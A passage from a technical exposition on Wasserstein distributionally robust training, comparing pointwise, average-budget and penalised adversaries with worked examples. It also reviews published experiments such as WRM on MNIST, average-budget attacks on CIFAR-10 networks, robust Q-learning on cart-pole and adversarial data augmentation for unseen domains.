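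The earlier threshold example shows the additional attacks. An average budget of ρ = 0.03 matches a pointwise cap of ε = 0.173. With the threshold at 1.1, the pointwise adversary can push the negative at 1 across it but not the negative at 0, which is 1.1 away, so the error rate is 33.3%. The average-budget adversary also pushes part of the mass at 0 across, which raises the error rate to 35.5%. With the threshold at 2.5, the nearest examples are 1.5 away, so the pointwise adversary causes no errors, while the average-budget adversary causes an error rate of 1.3%.

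In principle, the difference can be much larger. An adversary with an average budget can move one of $n$ examples by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ and leave the rest unchanged. With 50,000 training images, that is about 224 times the pointwise cap.

These comparisons hold only when both adversaries use the same norm to measure the distance between two images. Bai and colleagues treat the choice of norm as separate from the order of the Wasserstein distance. The order determines how freely the adversary can distribute perturbations across images, and the norm determines how freely it can distribute them across the pixels of one image. An attack that caps the largest pixel change in each image and an attack with an average budget in Euclidean distance differ in both order and norm, so their radii are not directly comparable.

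### Two examples with different slopes

Suppose the losses at two equally weighted examples rise at constant rates of 1 and 3 per unit of distance. The pointwise adversary with ε = 0.1 moves each example by 0.1. The losses rise by 0.1 and 0.3, so the mean loss rises by 0.20.

An adversary with an average budget of ρ = 0.01 does better by moving the examples unequally. Moving an example with slope $g$ by a distance $s$ adds $gs$ to its loss and uses $s^2$ of the budget, so at distance $s$ further movement adds loss at a rate of $g/(2s)$ per unit of budget. The adversary could gain by shifting budget to an example with a higher rate, so at the optimum the rates are equal and the distances are proportional to the slopes. With this budget, the distances are about 0.045 and 0.134, and the mean loss rises by about 0.224.

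The matching penalty equals the common rate, which is about 11.2 for both examples, since 1/(2 × 0.0447) ≈ 3/(2 × 0.134) ≈ 11.2. With a penalty of γ = 11.2 per unit of squared distance, the adversary moves each example by $g/(2\gamma)$, which gives the same two distances.

The agreement ends as soon as the slopes change, as the table shows for fixed ε, ρ and γ.

| | Pointwise cap, ε = 0.1 | Average budget, ρ = 0.01 | Price, γ = 11.2 |
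|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes 1 and 3: distances moved | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.045 and 0.134 | 0.045 and 0.134 |
| Rise in mean loss | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Slopes 2 and 6: distances moved | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.045 and 0.134 | 0.089 and 0.268 |
| Rise in mean loss | 0.400 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Slopes 1 and 6: distances moved | 0.100 and 0.100 | 0.023 and 0.139 | 0.045 and 0.268 |
| Rise in mean loss | 0.350 | 0.430 | 0.827 |

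When both slopes double, the adversary with the average budget makes the same moves and the added loss doubles. The penalised adversary doubles both distances, because each unit of movement now adds twice as much loss while the penalty function is unchanged. Its added loss quadruples, and so does the achieved radius, from 0.01 to 0.04.

In the last two rows, only the steeper slope has doubled. The adversary with the average budget reduces the other example's movement from 0.045 to 0.023 so that it can move the steeper one further. The penalised adversary still moves the other example by 0.045 because it optimises each example separately.

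Multiplying the loss by two, for instance by summing over two outputs instead of averaging, doubles both slopes. This does not change which points a capped adversary chooses, but for a penalised adversary it is equivalent to halving γ. Because γ is an amount of loss per squared distance, a value that suits one loss function may not suit another. The radius ρ is a squared distance between data points, so its meaning does not depend on the loss function.

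### The gradient terms that each adversary adds

Real losses are approximately linear over short distances. Let $g_i$ be the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at example $i$. A short move of length $s_i$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $g_i s_i$, and the calculation for two examples carries over to $n$ examples.

The pointwise adversary sets every $s_i$ to ε. The adversary with the average budget makes $s_i$ proportional to $g_i$, with the total fixed by ρ. The penalised adversary again sets $s_i = g_i/(2\gamma)$, for a net gain of $g_i^2/(4\gamma)$. Training against each of them is then approximately ordinary training with an extra term:

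$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon\,\frac1n\sum_i g_i \qquad \text{average budget: } \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2} \qquad \text{price: } \frac{1}{4\gamma}\,\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2$$

For slopes of 1 and 3, the terms are 0.200, 0.224 and 0.112. The last is half of the second because the robust surrogate counts the loss after payment, and the penalised adversary pays out half of what it gains. Write $M$ for the mean of the squared gradients. Minimising $\gamma\rho + M/(4\gamma)$ over γ gives back the average-budget term $\sqrt{\rho M}$, with a matching penalty of

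$$\gamma^* = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{M}{\rho}}$$

If the distance between images is not Euclidean, the gradient's length is measured differently. When the distance is the largest change to any pixel, $g_i$ is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives.

Gao and colleagues prove the first two approximations when the gradient does not change too abruptly between nearby points. In the simplest version of their condition, the gradients at any two points differ by at most a constant $h$ times the distance between them. The worst-case loss then differs from the approximation by at most $h\varepsilon^2$ under the pointwise cap and $h\rho$ under the average budget. The extra terms in the approximations shrink in proportion to ε and √ρ, so the errors become negligible by comparison as the radius goes to zero. Their general condition also covers gradients that vary less smoothly, provided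 that the Wasserstein distance is of high enough order. García Trillos and García Trillos assume that a single bound on the second derivatives holds for all permitted parameters, so the same error bound applies to every model that training might reach. The worst-case loss of a minimiser of the approximate objective then exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant multiple of the squared distance radius, and the same holds with the two objectives exchanged.

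Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, assume less smoothness but exclude the pointwise case. For squared distance, they require a gradient that is continuous and grows no faster than linearly in the features. They also require best models to exist at small radii and to approach a best ordinary model as the radius shrinks. Under these conditions, they calculate how fast the worst-case loss, minimised over models, first rises with √ρ. The rate is the smallest root-mean-square gradient among the models that are optimal for ordinary training. At very small radii, robust training therefore reduces worst-case loss no more, to first order in √ρ, than choosing the least sensitive of these models. Bartl and colleagues suggest the same root-mean-square gradient as a measure of a network's robustness that does not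 depend on a particular attack algorithm.

The price term needs a large γ instead of a small radius. If the gradient changes by at most $h$ per unit of distance, completing the square puts the net gain at example $i$ between

$$\frac{g_i^2}{4\gamma+2h} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_i^2}{4\gamma-2h}$$

as long as 2γ is above $h$. That is the same condition as the one for strong concavity, and near its edge the upper limit becomes arbitrarily large. The approximation is good only when 2γ is well above $h$.

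The two regression models from the previous section show how badly it can fail. The gradient of the squared error has length $2b|r|$, so the penalty term is $b^2\,\mathrm{MSE}/\gamma$ and the average-budget term is $2b\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{MSE}}$.

| | Model A, exact | Model A, approximate | Model B, exact | Model B, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget, ρ = 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
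| Price, γ = 6 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.83 |

At γ = 6 the exact penalised objective favours A, but the gradient approximation favours B. For B, $h$ is 8 and 2γ is only 12, so the penalised adversary moves the data far enough for curvature to matter. Someone who trains with a squared-gradient term because it takes less compute than searching for perturbations may therefore get a different model from the one the exact objective favours. Under the cap, both columns favour B.

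Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, supplies the next correction for the average budget. It consists of moving each data point as the first-order calculation prescribes and then also counting the curvature along the way. For squared distance this adds

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\cdot\frac{\sum_i g_i^2\,k_i}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

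where $k_i$ is the curvature of the loss at example $i$ in the direction of its move. Examples with steep gradients thus dominate this term as well. For model B it comes to 0.16, exactly the part that the approximation of 1.07 misses. The theorem itself does not cover that case, because it assumes a data distribution without point masses and a loss that curves downward, whereas a sample consists of point masses and squared error curves upward.

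### What happens to a few fragile examples

The three terms treat uneven gradients differently. For example, two models may have the same ordinary loss on 1,000 examples but different slopes. The uneven model has a slope of 1 at 990 examples and 30 at the other ten, while the even model has a slope of 2 everywhere. The table uses a penalty of γ = 10, which matches ρ = 0.01 for the even model.

| Extra term | Uneven model | Even model |
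|---|---|---|
| Pointwise cap, ε = 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.200 |
| Average budget, ρ = 0.01 | 0.316 | 0.200 |
| Price, γ = 10 | 0.250 | 0.100 |

Pointwise training favours the uneven model. It weights a slope of 30 only 30 times as heavily as a slope of 1, so the lower slopes at 990 examples outweigh the ten very fragile ones. The other two objectives square the slopes before averaging them, and so favour the even model. Against the uneven model, the adversary with the average budget uses 90% of its budget on the ten fragile examples and moves each of them by 0.95, nearly ten times the pointwise cap. The penalised adversary moves them by 1.5 and reaches an achieved radius of 0.025, two and a half times the radius that γ = 10 produces against the even model. The straight-line approximation is least reliable for moves this long, so the figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

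The distances also determine how strongly training reduces the slope at each example. If the slope at one example falls slightly, the extra term falls at a rate equal to the distance that the adversary moves that example, divided by $n$. Under a pointwise limit, this rate is the same for every example. Under an average budget or a penalty, it is proportional to the slope, so training concentrates on the fragile examples. This may be desirable if a steep slope belongs to a rare kind of patient on whom the model is unreliable, but not if it belongs to a mislabelled image that no model should fit.

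The average-budget and price terms both increase with the mean squared gradient $M$, so they push the parameters in the same direction, but their relative strength changes during training. Halving every slope halves the average-budget term and quarters the price term. With γ fixed, the adversary therefore becomes milder as the model becomes smoother.

### Attacks with an average budget

According to Bai and colleagues, until 2023 even the papers that trained networks against an average-budget adversary tested them with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues used the first-order calculation to build an attack for the Wasserstein ball. For squared cost (order 2), each step moves every test image by a distance proportional to the length of its gradient, then scales the perturbations back to keep the whole test set within budget. With order infinity, the attack reduces to the standard projected-gradient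 attack.

They applied it to leading networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to withstand pointwise attacks on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. For comparison they used AutoAttack, a combination of pointwise attacks that is the usual benchmark. The table gives the average share of test images the networks still classified correctly. Within each column, both kinds of attack use the same radius.

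| Attack | Largest pixel change, √ρ = 8/255 | Euclidean distance, √ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Average budget, cross-entropy loss | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Average budget, margin loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Average budget, rectified margin loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

In three of the four cases with the first two losses, the attack with the average budget did less damage than AutoAttack. The strongest attack with that budget would do at least as much damage as AutoAttack, so the search must have missed better attacks. It missed them because cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and the margin loss, which compares the score of the correct class with that of its strongest rival, both keep rising after an image is misclassified. An attack that tries to raise either loss therefore uses budget on images that are already misclassified. The rectified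 loss is flat once an image is misclassified, which frees the budget for images further from the decision boundary. With the rectified loss, accuracy fell 12 points below the pointwise figure for pixel changes and 14 points below it for Euclidean distance.

A network's robustness to pointwise attacks is thus a poor guide to its accuracy under an average budget, even at the same nominal radius. The true gap may be wider, because a better search could only lower the figures in the last row. An adversary with an average budget sees the whole test set and can change easy images less so that it can alter hard ones by more than 8/255. Somebody who tampers with a single photograph can't make this trade. The average budget is therefore a closer fit for a shift in the conditions that produce the images than for an attacker who has to keep every change invisible.

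In the same experiments, Bai and colleagues used the first-order approximation to estimate a lower limit on accuracy under attack, which was about 50 times faster than running the attack. The estimates were reliable at small radii. For pointwise attacks at 8/255, a standard radius in research on adversarial examples, the estimated lower limit was above the measured accuracy for some networks, so the approximation is already unreliable at that radius.

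### Training against an average budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) then trained with such an attack. They replaced the pointwise cap in TRADES with an average budget of √ρ = 8/255, measuring each image's perturbation by its largest pixel change. They did not use a fixed penalty because a given γ may be far from optimal for the intended budget.

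An average budget is hard to apply when training in small batches, because the right distance for each image depends on the gradients at all the others. Bai and colleagues estimated the root-mean-square gradient from a random tenth of the training set and set each batch's budget in proportion to the batch's own root-mean-square gradient. To first order, this is equivalent to applying the matching penalty $\gamma^* = \sqrt{M/\rho}/2$ to every image and re-estimating that penalty as the network changes. The batch version was weaker than the full attack on all five networks they tested, by up to 7 points of accuracy, but stronger than the pointwise attack.

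The five networks came from RobustBench and had all undergone pointwise adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES network and a 2024 network by Chen and Lee were trained only on CIFAR-10. A network by Gowal and colleagues was trained with extra photographs, and those by Cui and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were each trained with 20 million synthetic images. Bai's group slightly perturbed each network's weights or reset its last layer, then trained it for up to 20 more epochs on 40,000 of the original CIFAR-10 images. They held out 10,000 images to choose the best epoch. The table shows test accuracy before and after this fine-tuning, for the best of the settings they tried.

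| Network | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | Average-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

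For every network, accuracy under the average-budget attack rose by between 1 and 10 points, and accuracy on unaltered images fell. Pointwise robustness improved in the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10 and declined in the other three. The average budget may not have caused that decline. Fine-tuning used a much smaller set of images than those three networks had originally trained on, and Bai and colleagues expect their method to help less when the set is smaller.

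The gains are hard to attribute to the average budget alone, because each network is compared with itself before the extra training rather than with a copy that received the same extra training against a pointwise adversary. Some of the improvement in the first two networks, whose pointwise robustness also rose, may come from the additional epochs. The test attack is also from the same family as the training attack, so a different attack might find weaknesses that this one misses.

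The results also depended heavily on the settings. Retraining only the last layer of Zhang and colleagues' network lowered its accuracy under the average-budget attack to between 38% and 42%. Retraining all of Cui and colleagues' network with the higher of two learning rates lowered its accuracy under that attack to about 19%. For users who care about both threats, Bai and colleagues propose training from scratch on the sum of a pointwise term and an average-budget term, but left this for later work because of the computation it requires.

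## Training with a fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty γ, the adversary perturbs each example independently, so training can take one example at a time, as ordinary training does. Sinha and colleagues built their method, WRM, on this property. Under an average budget, the perturbation of one example depends on the others, so Bai and colleagues had to estimate gradients across the training set before they could perturb one batch of images. The hard part of training with a fixed penalty is finding the worst version of each example, and this search has guarantees only when γ is large relative to the curvature of the loss.

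### The algorithm

Starting from parameters $\theta_t$, each round of WRM has three steps.

1. Draw an example $z_t$ from the training set.
2. Starting at $z_t$, climb the function $\ell(\theta_t; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_t)$ by gradient ascent in $z$, and stop near the top at a point $\hat z_t$.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the parameters, but at the perturbed point: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; \hat z_t)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size.

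Without the second step this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

A training set with one example, with feature $x=1$ and label $y=2$, illustrates the arithmetic. The model predicts $\beta x$ with squared-error loss, and the adversary changes $x$ to maximise the loss minus a penalty of γ = 2 times the squared distance moved. At β = 0.5, the adversary lowers $x$ to 0.571, which raises the loss from 2.25 to 2.94 and incurs a penalty of 0.37. The slope of the loss in β at the perturbed point is −1.96, so a gradient step of size 0.1 raises β to about 0.70. Further rounds bring β to 1, where the adversary moves $x$ to 0. The prediction then no longer depends on β, so training stops. Ordinary training would continue to β = 2, which fits the example exactly but makes the prediction twice as sensitive to errors in $x$ as it is at β = 1.

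### Why the gradient can be taken at the perturbed point

The third step treats $\hat z_t$ as if it were a fixed piece of data. That looks like a mistake, because the worst point moves whenever θ changes. Write $z^*(\theta)$ for the worst point and apply the chain rule to the robust surrogate:

$$\nabla_\theta \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z^*) + \left(\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z\left[\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)\right]_{z = z^*}$$

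The last factor is the gradient of the adversary's objective at its maximum, which is zero, so only the first term remains. This result is Danskin's theorem, known in economics as the envelope theorem. The cost does not depend on θ, so γ affects the parameter step only through $z^*$.

The single-example problem confirms this. Its surrogate has the closed form $2(2-\beta)^2/(2-\beta^2)$, whose slope is −1.96 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1. The algorithm found the same slopes without differentiating the adversary's move.

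The argument requires a single best point, because if two points tie, the gradients at those points can differ and the surrogate can have a corner. The ascent must also reach the best point rather than a lower peak. Strong concavity ensures both conditions.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the data changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. (This $L$ is the constant $h$ of the gradient approximations in the previous section.) The loss then rises above its tangent by at most $L/2$ times the squared distance:

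$$\ell(\theta; z') \le \ell(\theta; z) + \langle \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z),\, z' - z\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

A cost is $m$-strongly convex if it rises above its own tangent by at least $m/2$ times the squared distance. Multiply that inequality by γ and subtract it from the one for the loss. With $f(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$ the result is

$$f(z') \le f(z) + \langle \nabla f(z),\, z'-z\rangle - \frac{\gamma m - L}{2}\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

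So $f$ is strongly concave whenever $\gamma m > L$. Sinha and colleagues state the condition for $m = 1$, which gives $\gamma > L$. Their experiments use squared distance, which has $m = 2$, so $\gamma > L/2$ is enough.

For the regression models of the earlier sections, $L = 2b^2$ and the condition is γ > b². The penalised loss was infinite below that value, so the threshold is exact for squared error. For other losses, the penalised loss can remain finite below the threshold.

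A smooth version of the threshold classifier shows what can go wrong. It has a negative example at $x = -1$ and a decision threshold at 0, and the loss $1/(1+e^{-4x})$ replaces the count of mistakes. The loss is 0.02 at the example, 0.5 at the threshold and close to 1 for large $x$. Its largest curvature is 1.54, so with squared distance the safe range is γ > 0.77.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
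| Peaks of loss minus payment | −0.96 | −0.83 and 0.15 |
| Loss at each peak | 0.02 | 0.03 and 0.64 |
| Loss minus payment at each peak | 0.019 | 0.023 and 0.117 |
| Where ascent from −1 stops | −0.96 | −0.83 |

At γ = 1 the function has one peak, and ascent finds it. At γ = 0.4 the adversary does best by moving the example across the classification threshold to 0.15, but a valley lies in between and ascent stops on the near side. The search returns a surrogate of 0.023 when the true value is 0.117. Training then takes its gradient at a point that is still classified correctly, as though no worthwhile attack existed. For γ between roughly 0.54 and 0.77, the function bends upwards in places but still has only one peak, so ascent can still find the maximum when the penalty is slightly below the threshold for concavity, though this is not guaranteed.

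Once γ is above the threshold, the margin determines how quickly gradient ascent approaches the peak. With squared distance, the downward curvature of $f$ lies between $2\gamma - L$ and $2\gamma + L$. Each step of size $1/(2\gamma+L)$ then multiplies the distance to the peak by at most $2L/(2\gamma + L)$. In the example, this factor is 0.87 at γ = 1 and 0.27 at γ = 5. Sinha and colleagues use fifteen steps, which are guaranteed to remove 88% of the distance at γ = 1 and practically all of it at γ = 5.

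### How fast training converges

Most of the conditions in the convergence theorem bound how fast gradients change. Let $K$ bound the change in the parameter gradient per unit of movement in θ. Let $J$ bound the change in the parameter gradient per unit of movement in the data, and the change in the data gradient per unit of movement in θ. When θ moves by one unit, the worst point moves by at most $J/(\gamma - L)$, for a 1-strongly convex cost. The surrogate's own gradient therefore changes at a rate of at most

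$$L_\phi = K + \frac{J^2}{\gamma - L}$$

Let σ² bound the variance of the gradient from a single random example, let Δ be the gap between the initial value of the penalised objective and its lowest value, and suppose every climb ends within δ of the top. With a suitable constant step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla_\theta S_{\theta_t}(\gamma)\right\|_2^2 \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2J^2}{\gamma - L}\,\delta$$

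For squared distance, replace $\gamma - L$ with $2\gamma - L$.

The first term falls as $1/\sqrt T$, the standard rate for ordinary training of a smooth non-convex model. Four times as many steps halve the term, but it bounds the squared length of the gradient, so halving the length takes sixteen times as many.

The second term does not shrink with $T$. If the inner maximisation stops at a value δ below the maximum, the point it reaches is at most $\sqrt{2\delta/(\gamma - L)}$ from the maximiser, because a strongly concave function falls off at least quadratically around its peak. The parameter gradient is then wrong by up to $J$ times that distance. These errors may all point the same way, so averaging over many steps does not remove them. With $J = 1$ and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.04 when γ exceeds $L$ by 0.5, and 0.4 when it exceeds $L$ by 0.05. More inner steps reduce δ quickly,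 at least when γ is well above $L$.

The theorem guarantees a point where the gradient of the penalised objective is small, but for a neural network such a point need not give a good model. Sinha and colleagues note that if the loss is convex in θ, known methods minimise the objective itself at the $1/\sqrt T$ rate.

The constants must also hold for every θ that training might reach, which is harder to satisfy. Even linear regression fails this requirement, since $L = 2b^2$ grows without limit as the coefficients grow. In practice one can only check the current model, by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training point. In a later version of the paper, with Riccardo Volpi as a fourth author, Sinha and colleagues add explicit smoothness bounds for neural networks and test adversarial training on larger classification problems.

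### ReLU networks and smooth activations

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation function in deep learning, outputs $\max(0, x)$. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, so no finite $L$ exists and no γ meets the condition.

If the loss is $\max(0,x)$ and an example lies a short distance $d$ to the left of the kink, the slope at the example is zero, so gradient ascent never leaves it. But the adversary would gain by crossing the kink if $d$ is less than $1/(4\gamma)$. This affects examples within 0.025 of the kink at γ = 10, and within 0.0025 at γ = 100. Raising γ shrinks this range but never eliminates it, and a deep network has many kinks.

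Sinha and colleagues also show that finding worst-case perturbations of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is known to solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof, which they credit essentially to Katz and colleagues' 2017 work on verifying networks, starts from the 3-SAT problem. There one must decide whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression $1 - \max(0, 1-a-b-c)$ is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. ReLU units can thus check the conditions, and a fast method for maximising the network's output over its inputs would solve 3-SAT as well. (The full proof also has to deal with fractional inputs.)

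The NP-hardness result shows that hard ReLU networks exist, but not whether trained networks are among them. The search in the proof is also over a box, which caps the change to each input. Sinha and colleagues cite the lemma for the penalised search too, but their statement of it has no penalty term.

They advise replacing ReLUs with smooth activations such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU). An ELU outputs $x$ for positive inputs and $e^x - 1$ for negative ones, so its slope approaches 1 from both sides of the origin and does not jump. Smooth activations make $L$ finite, but it can still be large. A smooth function steep enough to be close to a ReLU needs a correspondingly large γ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues complain that a safe γ hardly perturbs the data in realistic networks, and this is because $L$ is large.

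### When the cost is the largest pixel change

Smooth activations do not help if the cost lacks curvature. The penalty that corresponds to a cap on the largest pixel change would use the cost $\|x-x_0\|_\infty^2$, the square of that change. Suppose the adversary has already changed one pixel by 1. Changing a second pixel by 0.5 does not increase the cost, because the largest change is still 1. The penalty is therefore constant in that direction, and if the loss curves upwards there, no γ can make the adversary's objective concave. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover this cost.

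Plain gradient ascent also works badly, because the penalty's gradient acts only on the pixels with the largest change. Sinha and colleagues propose a heuristic from a family called proximal algorithms. Each round first takes a gradient step on the loss alone. It then cuts back every pixel whose change exceeds a common level $\tau$, chosen so that

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, v_i - \tau) = 2\gamma\eta\,\tau$$

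where $v_i$ is the size of the change to pixel $i$ and η is the step size. With changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and $2\gamma\eta = 1$, the level is 0.267: the first two changes shrink to 0.267 and the third stays as it is. A standard pointwise attack also clips each pixel, but at a fixed ε. Here the clipping level depends on γ and on how far the other pixels have moved.

### Results on synthetic data

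Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on the two-dimensional task with a circular boundary. They trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units at γ = 2, once with ReLUs and once with ELUs. With ELUs, this penalty made the inner search strongly concave at every training point.

They compared WRM with ordinary training and the fast-gradient method, which moves each example once, by a fixed distance ε, in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The symmetric boundary described earlier came from the ELU network. With ReLUs, WRM again pushed the boundary further outwards than the other two methods, but the boundary remained somewhat lopsided. This is what the theory predicts, although the evidence consists of pictures of the boundaries of very small networks.

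### Results on MNIST

The main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network of three convolutional layers with ELUs. Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image. That norm is 9.21, so γ was about 0.37. At the end of training, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

The comparison covered five networks. One was trained in the ordinary way, one with WRM, and three against pointwise attacks: the fast-gradient method, its iterated version, and the projected-gradient method of Madry and colleagues. All the iterative methods took 15 inner steps. WRM and the three baselines measured perturbations by Euclidean distance.

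Every network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly, so they differed little in clean accuracy. Under projected-gradient attacks, all four adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinarily trained one, and the network trained with WRM made the fewest. This held whether the attack limited Euclidean distance or the largest pixel change, and weaker fast-gradient attacks gave the same ordering. The projected-gradient result is stronger evidence for WRM because the attack is the one used to train the projected-gradient baseline, rather than the one used to train WRM.

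Two further comparisons used a penalised adversary, which is closer to what WRM trains against. Sinha and colleagues attacked all five networks with this adversary and measured how far it moved the test images. The distances differed by orders of magnitude and were smallest for WRM's network, so its loss was the flattest around the test images. They also lowered the penalty until each network misclassified a particular 8. The iterated fast-gradient network classified it as a 2, the projected-gradient network as a 0, and the other three, including WRM's, as a 3. From a small selection of digits, they judged that WRM's errors looked consistently reasonable to the human eye.

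WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training in a simple TensorFlow implementation, about the same as other adversarial methods. Most of the extra time presumably goes on the inner gradient ascent, which needs a new gradient at every step. Sinha and colleagues' claim that moderate robustness requires essentially no extra computation refers to the number of parameter steps in the convergence theorem, not running time.

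### Were the baselines matched fairly?

WRM is trained with a fixed penalty and the baselines with a cap on each perturbation, so Sinha and colleagues had to choose a cap comparable to the penalty. They trained WRM first, measured its achieved radius $\hat\rho$ on the training set, and set the baselines' cap to $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\hat\rho}$. If the pointwise adversary moves every image by the full $\varepsilon$, both adversaries move the images by the same root-mean-square distance.

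That conversion is sensible, but it equalises the adversaries less than it seems to. The penalised adversary can move a fragile image further than ε and move others less, so at equal average distance it is more dangerous than an adversary capped at ε. The cap used to train the baselines also comes from the finished WRM network, where images are hardest to move. The same γ would have produced a larger radius on any of the baseline networks, and probably on WRM's own network earlier in training, before its loss became flat.

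All the networks kept 99% clean accuracy, so the baselines might well have stayed accurate at a larger ε. Training them at several values of ε and comparing networks at equal clean accuracy would have shown how much of WRM's advantage comes from the penalty and how much from the choice of ε.

A second experiment on MNIST supports the same conclusion. Sinha and colleagues capped the largest pixel change in the baselines' training attacks at the average of the largest pixel change that WRM's adversary made. A Euclidean adversary concentrates on a few influential pixels, so this average is relatively large and the baselines faced a stronger attack. At small budgets, WRM now matched the other methods instead of beating them. However, the norm changed along with the budget, so the comparison does not show which change closed the gap. Neither experiment supports a claim about large perturbations,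 where WRM did worse than the baselines.

### Balancing a pole under altered physics

The method extends to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode ends when the pole falls, the cart strays too far, or 400 steps have passed. Sinha and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state. The table divided the pole's angle into 30 intervals and its speed of rotation into 15.

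In the robust version, an adversary alters the state that follows each action. It looks for a state with a low reward, subject to a penalty of γ times the cost of the change. The reward is highest when the pole is vertical, so in effect the adversary keeps tipping the pole a little further than the physics would. The agent trains only with the original pole and gravity. To test it, Sinha and colleagues halved or doubled the pole's mass and length, divided or multiplied gravity by five, and ran 1,000 trials in each environment.

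| Environment | Ordinary agent, steps | Robust agent, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The gains in the three harder environments are far larger than the standard errors, which are below 5 steps. However, those errors measure variation between trials, not between separately trained agents. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the disturbances made it explore more, but they did not test this.

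The experiment does not compare the penalised method with a constrained one. The distance that the penalised adversary moves the state depends on the agent's policy, which changes throughout training, so the researchers saw no well-defined ε to give a pointwise method. The table therefore supports training against an adversary, but does not show whether a penalty is better than a constraint.

### Generating data for unseen domains

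WRM is best suited to small, nearly invisible perturbations, but two of its developers, Namkoong and Duchi, soon joined a group that used the penalty for visible changes. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) aimed to train a model on one kind of image so that it would work on kinds absent from its training data, such as street scenes in different weather.

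They changed the cost so that it compares two images by the network's internal features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, instead of their pixels. Changing an image's colour or texture then adds little to this cost as long as the network still represents the image similarly. For a classifier with a softmax output, they show that a large penalty acts as a regulariser on the final layer. The extra term is proportional to the squared distance between the correct class's weight vector and the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It is therefore small where the network is confident and right.

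The training procedure also differs from that of WRM, which discards each perturbed example after one parameter step. Volpi and colleagues alternate between training for a while and perturbing a batch of images, which they add permanently to the training set. Later rounds can perturb images that earlier rounds have already altered, so the data can drift further from the originals than it would in a single round of perturbation. Volpi and colleagues call the procedure heuristic.

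They trained digit classifiers on 10,000 MNIST images and tested them on four other collections, averaging over ten runs. On street-view house numbers (SVHN), digits over coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) and synthetic digits (SYN), accuracy was higher than with ordinary training for every value of γ they show. The feature-based cost also did better on unseen domains than the pixel-based one. Accuracy fell on USPS, a set of scanned digits that closely resembles MNIST. They think this is because a worst-case adversary does not explore domains so close to the original.

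Choosing γ is harder here than in WRM, because nobody knows in advance how far the new domain will be from the training data, and there is no data from it for validation. Volpi and colleagues trained seven models with γ from 1 to one millionth and, for each test image, used the model with the most confident prediction. This raised accuracy further in several tests, though again not on USPS. In a second task, labelling every pixel of simulated street scenes, they arbitrarily set γ to 1 and saw no strong relation between γ and the results. The method usually beat ordinary training, and always did when the training images showed night scenes.

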